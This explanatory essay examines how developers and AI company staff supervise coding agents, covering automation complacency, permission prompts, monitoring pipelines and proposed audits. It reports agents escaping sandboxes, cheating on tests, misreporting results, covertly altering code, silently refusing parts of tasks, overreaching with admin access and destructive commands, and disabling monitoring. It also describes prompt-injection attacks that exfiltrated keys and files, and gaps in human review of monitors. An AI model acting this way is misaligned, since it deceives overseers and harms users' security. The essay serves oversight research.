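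The participants did not realise how much they had missed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect. A developer's confidence in the code may therefore be little more reliable than a pilot's "phantom memory" of having confirmed an engine fire. The time they took was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

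More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects: beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill, but the pattern resembles that among radiologists. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference, which agrees with the older finding that practice with an automated system does not cure complacency. Using an agent many times mostly teaches people that it tends to be right, so it helps them less than knowing Python does when they need to think of what could be wrong.

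A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, consistent with the first-failure effect, but the change was brief. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This finding is only suggestive, because the Berlin students' checking showed no such decline, the 11 tasks came from six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty.

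Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but better at recognising what the checks revealed. Practice could explain part of the improvement. In ordinary work, developers may not get this feedback for months, because a silent defect can stay hidden until a customer asks for a refund.

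The experiment had no comparison group that reviewed a colleague's code or wrote its own, so it cannot show how many of the missed defects participants would have caught if a person had written the code. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

### The shortcuts developers take

Developers describe similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. To supervise the agent, these developers listed things it must not delete, drew up plans with it and divided large tasks into small ones before it started. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly, and relied mainly on reviewing the result.

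The developers took shortcuts to make the review manageable. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although tests can pass when the code has a silent defect. Others skimmed the changes and the agent's explanations for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it. This developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

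Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the hardest of these shortcuts to defend. Developers who do this rely on the agent most where they are least able to notice its mistakes, even though it is no more reliable there. Reading every line does not solve the problem for someone who doesn't know what a wrong line looks like. Bainbridge raised the same difficulty about people who monitor computers.

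Other shortcuts are sensible in some settings. Some developers let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while one working on a larger system approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Moray and Inagaki would presumably consider both approaches reasonable. Full review also takes a lot of work. Developers find it harder to read code they did not write, and each time the agent corrects something, they may have to reread everything in case it has changed other parts.

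In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked about permission prompts in interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's permission questions, 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. About a third had become less careful over time. Most said they looked more closely at unexpected requests and at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

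These answers are hard to reconcile with the finding that only 13.6 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command. The survey respondents may be more careful than the testers, either in general or only with their own projects. They may also overestimate how carefully they read, as Dissanayake's participants overestimated their solutions.

Pressure from other work mattered here, as it did in the flight simulations. One interviewee said that three hours before a deadline, they would read nothing, test whether the program worked, and ship it. Another had refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

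Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People who wrote their own rules in advance stopped less overreach than those who approved each action or left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The rules they chose were mostly "ask", so they were still prompted for approval, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

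### From approving each step to interrupting

Experienced users tend to supervise agents differently from beginners. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

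Anthropic suggests that these users have switched from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that a rise in automatic approval is not necessarily a rise in complacency. Someone who has to approve each action can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt.

The rise in interruptions is small, however. The Decoder observed that even experienced users left the agent alone in more than 90 per cent of cases. Their turns may also contain more actions, giving them more opportunities to interrupt. In Anthropic's later analysis, each instruction from a user with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. If experienced and new users differ by as much, the experienced users' 9 interruptions per 100 turns equal 0.75 per 100 actions, and the new users' 5 equal 1 per 100. Experienced users would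 then be interrupting slightly less often per action.

Not every interruption catches a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The data also come from people with different amounts of experience. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case experience would have changed them less than it appears to have.

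When developers switch from approving an agent's actions to interrupting them, they are likely to make a different kind of mistake. Someone who accepts a bad command at a permission prompt makes a commission error. Someone who lets the agent run may make an omission error, because no prompt requires a decision. To catch a problem, they have to be watching and understand what they see. Half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% had grown to over 45 minutes. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

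Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that interrupting an agent works only if users have the knowledge and attention to notice it going off course, and that this becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several at once. The company has therefore put much of its effort into limiting what an agent can reach, for example by blocking network access. Like the interlocks on the Therac-20, these limits work whether or not anyone is watching. They also reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent.

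### Learning to program with AI

People who knew more about the task got better results in both Anthropic's usage data and Dissanayake's experiment. In Anthropic's data, sessions reached "verified success" 15 per cent of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28 to 33 per cent when the user seemed at least intermediate. A model rated both expertise and success from transcripts, and passing tests could count as verification, so some of the successes may contain undetected defects. Still, if supervising an agent depends on this kind of knowledge, it matters whether people can acquire it while an AI does much of the work.

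*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly. They had to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them, and then take a quiz. Only some had an AI assistant for the tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The AI group was not significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes compared with 25.

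The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program doesn't work. PPC Land reports that participants without AI ran into an average of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Those without AI may have learned by working through the extra errors, as Bainbridge would have expected. The result is awkward for anyone who expects junior developers to supervise agents, since much of a reviewer's work is debugging.

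Participants' scores seemed to depend on how they used the AI. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Testing whether asking questions protects learning would require assigning people to do it.

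The experiment measured failure to gain a skill rather than deskilling, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. It also lasted only one session, and participants used an assistant rather than an agent that could do the whole job. An agent might leave people with even less to learn from. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study cited by Salerno and colleagues, students with coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well.

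Working developers report changes that could affect their skills over time. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less often, read less documentation and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but still found and fixed bugs about as much as before. They may be getting the same practice in other ways, or the agent may be finding the bugs for them. A survey of how often bugs get fixed cannot show which explanation is right.

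## AI company staff supervising their own models

Staff at AI companies also supervise agents, which often run on models that nobody outside the company has used. An internal model may work on the company's code and experiments for weeks before release, if the company releases it at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A mistake that staff miss in this work can end up in the next model.

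### The trusted-user argument

Some people argue that internal use is low risk because the users are vetted experts. The strongest version of the argument compares employees with the public. A company knows who its employees are, and it can check their backgrounds, log their work and withdraw their access within minutes. Hardly any of them will try to use the model to build a weapon or rob a bank, whereas a public release may reach millions of strangers, some of whom will. Employees also know how models fail and can read the commands that an agent wants to run. The company owns the computers, so it can limit what the model reaches and repair much of what it breaks. It is also better for employees to find a dangerous fault in the model before the public does.

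Anthropic has published part of this argument. It designed Claude Code's permission prompts on the assumption that the typical user is a developer, who is "highly likely to have the expertise" to judge what the agent is attempting. But that passage is about customers rather than staff, and the same article describes how quickly those customers began paying less attention. Anthropic does not make the full argument there or in its survey of its own staff.

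The argument is convincing about deliberate misuse but much weaker about accidents. Vetting makes malicious users less likely, but it has no effect on what a model does unasked and little effect on what a user notices. Anthropic divides the risks of agents into misuse by users (careless or malicious), misbehaviour by the model, and attacks from outside. Its examples of misbehaviour don't require an ill-intentioned user. Claude models have broken out of a sandbox (a restricted area meant to contain them) to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

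Outsiders can also exploit an honest employee. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like an ordinary request for help, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud access keys to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repeat attempts. The employee trusted the prompt much as the captain in NASA's collection trusted the first officer's account of their clearance, and a background check would not have predicted either mistake.

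Staff may also give a model far more access than the public does. Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse and the model's own errors each cause half the harm a public model does per hour of use. Vetting that prevented all misuse would halve the harm. But if the extra access made each error five times as harmful, an hour of internal use would do two and a half times as much harm as an hour of public use.

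### What staff say about their checking

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. In August 2025 they were using Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They preferred to hand over tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check.

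Some of the interviews are less reassuring. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed on their daily commute, trusting that it had "considered all options". This resembles the gradual drift that the attention model predicts. Another engineer relied on Claude for systems they did not know very well. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", a danger only someone with experience would have recognised.

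Several employees worried about losing that experience. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it takes the coding skills that may fade with heavy use. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants 42 years earlier. Some engineers occasionally did a task by hand to maintain their skills, while others thought they would never need them again.

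The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong views on Claude may have been likelier to answer. It also records what people believe about their checking, which was a poor guide among pilots and programmers. Logs of Claude Code use inside the company avoid this problem:

| Average per session at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 (February 2025) | 21.2 (August 2025) |
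| Messages from the user | 6.2 (February 2025) | 4.1 (August 2025) |
| Human interventions | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

The last row, from Anthropic's later study of agent autonomy, shows a 39 per cent fall in the average number of interventions per session. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, so staff had less reason to intervene. Whether they also became less watchful depends on the starting success rate. If it rose from 15 to 30 per cent, failures fell by only 18 per cent, and staff intervened less often per failure. If it rose from 40 to 80 per cent, failures fell by two-thirds, and staff intervened more often per failure. The comparison is also rough, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over sessions.

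More recent remarks suggest that some staff have stopped reading the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", said there was no choice but to have a second copy of the model read what the first had written, although people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

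Three people are too few to show how common this is. Leaving code unread is also not always careless, since a developer can check a program by testing it. But the Anthropic employee described losing track of the work, and someone who has lost track cannot judge whether the tests cover what matters.

### How much of the agents' work people read

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much research AI does, how well people and systems oversee it, and where computing power goes. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) combine Anthropic's figures with others that AI companies have published. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

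In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. AI led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means the agent completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do all three without understanding the result.

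AI monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them. That is one flagged transcript in 2,000, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. (The employee who started an agent may also have looked at its work, which these figures do not cover.)

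Reading every flagged transcript, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 people working full time, and most flags may be false alarms, as with drug alerts in hospitals. The reviewers therefore depend almost entirely on software to choose the right 50, and it would be wrong to call this complacency on their part. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

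In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. An AI monitor reads the whole record of a session within about half an hour of its end. Pistillo and colleagues calculated that the system passed between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 sessions to people. The monitoring covered most, but not all, of the settings in which the agents worked, and OpenAI listed standards for the reliability of human reviewers as future work.

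In a risk report published in May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that internal agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, meaning copies of a model running without permission. This conclusion is not an estimate of how often a reviewer would catch them.

### Three actions that an automated check stopped

The classifier that blocks dangerous commands for Claude Code's customers is also the default inside Anthropic. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that it stopped there:

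- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.
- An employee asked for permission to read billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

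No employee had asked for any of these actions, so vetting would not have prevented them. The first might have been impossible to undo, because someone could have copied the report before Anthropic took it down. But the cases do not show that the employees were complacent, because nobody knows whether they would have refused the commands if Claude had asked for approval, and the company chose the examples from an unknown number of cases.

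According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed that Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task and that the employees running them did not notice until a manual review three days later. This resembles an omission error, though the employees may have had little to notice if the agents refused silently.

### No experiment on the staff themselves

No published experiment measures complacency among AI company staff. To measure it, researchers would have to give staff an agent's work with a known flaw, ensure that signs of the flaw were visible, and compare the results with those of staff who did the work without an agent. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were working on somebody else's project, so their results cannot substitute for results from the company's own engineers.

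The closest evidence comes from outside analysts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who did not know that the agent had been assigned a side, chose its answer 86 per cent of the time.

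The analysts would have agreed with the agent half the time by chance. If the agent determined some of the decisions and the analysts made the rest independently, an agreement rate of 86 per cent implies that the agent determined about 72 per cent of them. The agent's lean also made analysts who had already taken a side 53 percentage points more likely to switch.

Both answers were reasonable, so the analysts who followed the agent made no error, and they may simply have found its case persuasive. It is worrying, though, that their own accounts showed so little of its influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test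 of whether experts still make the important decisions when they work with agents. AI researchers make many such decisions, including which experiment to run and how to read an ambiguous result. They may know more than these analysts about how models fail, but nobody has tested whether that makes them more independent.

### How the job compares with flying, medicine and plant control

The conditions that made other professionals check less can at least be compared with those at AI companies.

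An AI researcher's workload seems closer to a pilot's in a busy cockpit than to an operator's in a quiet control room. The attention model predicts complacency when other tasks compete with monitoring, and many engineers run several agents at once while doing other work. At OpenAI, agents put in 5.7 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A researcher who did nothing but check that work would have to review more than a working week's worth every day. Checking also delays the agent. Anthropic found that Claude sessions spent about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. Researchers therefore have more reason to hurry than pilots do, because an autopilot keeps flying while the pilot looks at the altimeter.

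Agents fail much more often than autopilots do, which should help reduce complacency. Staff expect faults, and many spend part of their day correcting them. The Berlin students who had seen an aid fail were more careful afterwards, but only about the kind of failure they had seen. Staff who see ordinary bugs every day may therefore get good at catching them but be no better prepared for an agent that leaks data or distorts a result. Serious failures like these are rarer, and as models improve, staff will probably get less practice even with ordinary bugs. A new model may also fail in different ways, so experience with the old one may not apply.

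A programmer often learns within seconds that a program has crashed, whereas a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for a year or more. Mistakes in AI research can take as long to surface as a missed cancer. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw in a trained model may be undetectable, and that correcting it can mean retraining the model.

AI company staff have no equivalent of a pilot's simulator checks or a nuclear operator's licensing examination. They have considerable technical knowledge, and knowledge helped radiologists and programmers catch more mistakes. But the captain at Strasbourg was new to the A320, and the first staff to use an internal model have even less experience to draw on, because nobody has used it for long.

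People can often undo mistakes in software more easily than mistakes in aviation or medicine, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code. Lighter checking is therefore reasonable for much of the work, provided that someone eventually notices the mistake and that it has not leaked a secret or permanently deleted something.

AI companies also have limits that work without an attentive person, but these are less secure than a refinery's trip system. High pressure cannot switch off the trip system, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have launched jobs with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic has acknowledged "simple ways to disable monitoring".

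The greatest difference from older automation is that a model may behave in ways that make its errors hard to see. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. Anthropic has found that Claude can cheat as a research agent by extracting the answers to a test from a remote system and reporting only its best results. The company used another Claude model to look for such cheating in about 1,600 transcripts. An engineer who relies on an agent's own summary is checking the machine against its own output, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did.

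Training could make this worse even if no model tries to deceive anyone. Companies commonly train a model using people's judgements of its answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight leads to poor training. If reviewers approve work that merely looks right, the next model may learn to produce more of it.

### Monitoring and containment in place of approvals

Anthropic's main response has been to rely less on people's approval. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate for real work may differ.

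Adding monitors helps most if they make different mistakes, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. A second monitor might then help as little as the second pilot did in the automation bias experiments.

Staff must also act quickly once a problem is detected. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues recommend measuring the whole delay. They also warn that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people read 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. The company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but they might arrive too late.

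Containment, or limiting what an agent can reach, has better support from older industries, where the Therac-20's interlocks did a similar job. In the phishing exercise, a block on sending data to outside addresses would have protected the access keys whatever the employee or Claude did. But engineers have to foresee the danger. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, needed to contact the company's own servers to work, so Anthropic allowed it to. An outsider then showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic closed the gap by allowing only requests that carried the user's own session key.

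### Planting flaws to test reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues propose hiding deliberate flaws in the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. A flaw might be a code change with a backdoor, a secret way into a system. US airport screeners already see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the assessors know. Apollo has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

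Planting flaws for reviewers to find is most like the laboratory remedy of letting trainees experience failures, which reduced later misses of the same kind. It would also give reviewers feedback they don't get when a defect shows no visible sign. The Berlin results suggest planting many kinds of flaw, including some that trigger no flag. Otherwise staff may learn to find little beyond the test items.

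The test would take time to produce a useful estimate. If one in ten of the 50 transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week contained a planted flaw, the company would have 50 results after ten weeks. If reviewers missed ten of the flaws, the estimated miss rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 per cent. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small improvement. Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of flaws in ordinary work, because people search harder when they know flaws are common or suspect a test.

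Pistillo and colleagues would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the decision-makers reject. This would test senior staff as well as reviewers, but it would produce far fewer results because a company makes few such decisions.

### Comprehension audits and practice without AI

Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question staff about work they have approved. The auditors would choose an experiment or a piece of software, study it and then call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would have to explain, without help from an AI, how it works, why they built it that way and how it fails. If there were an important part that nobody understood, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until someone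 could show that they understood it.

The paper calculates how many random audits it would take to find a widespread problem. If staff did not understand a quarter of their projects, 17 audits would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they did not understand 5 per cent, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. The paper also reports that in open-source AI projects the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen, which gives some reason to expect failures.

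This proposal has experimental support, because people who expected to justify their performance in an interview made fewer errors of automation bias. An audit would include such an interview, and staff would not know which of their projects the auditors might choose. But it would test understanding after the work was done, and understanding is only part of supervision. A person can understand a program well and still miss a changed line. Some people could also give a fluent explanation without having judged the matter for themselves, as the example of the analysts who repeated their agent's talking points suggests. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors ask unexpected follow-up questions. Asking for the best case against the team's choice might also help.

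Mitchell and colleagues focus on preserving people's ability to supervise agents, and suggest adding deliberate friction to the software, rotating overseers, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and helping them keep their skills. The last idea has the best support, from the 1996 experiment in which people briefly returned to manual monitoring. Friction has had more mixed results, and fatigue training could prove as weak as teaching pilots about automation bias. Some Anthropic engineers already choose to practise without Claude, but those who most need the practice may be the least likely to do it.

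### Outside assessors

Anthropic said in its measurements post that it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research led by AI. Their independence matters because a company that investigates itself may be too confident in its product, as AECL was after the Therac-25 overdoses.

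METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of such access. METR saw a great deal of internal evidence and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and describe in general terms what they covered. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment also dropped a planned check of how much computing power went to safety. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also had to rely heavily on non-public evidence.

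An outside assessor, like the second person in a cockpit, is more useful with their own source of information. Reading a company's summaries of its monitoring would be a weak check. A stronger one would be for the assessor to plant flaws for staff to find. The assessor could then publish the share that staff missed without revealing how the company trains its models.
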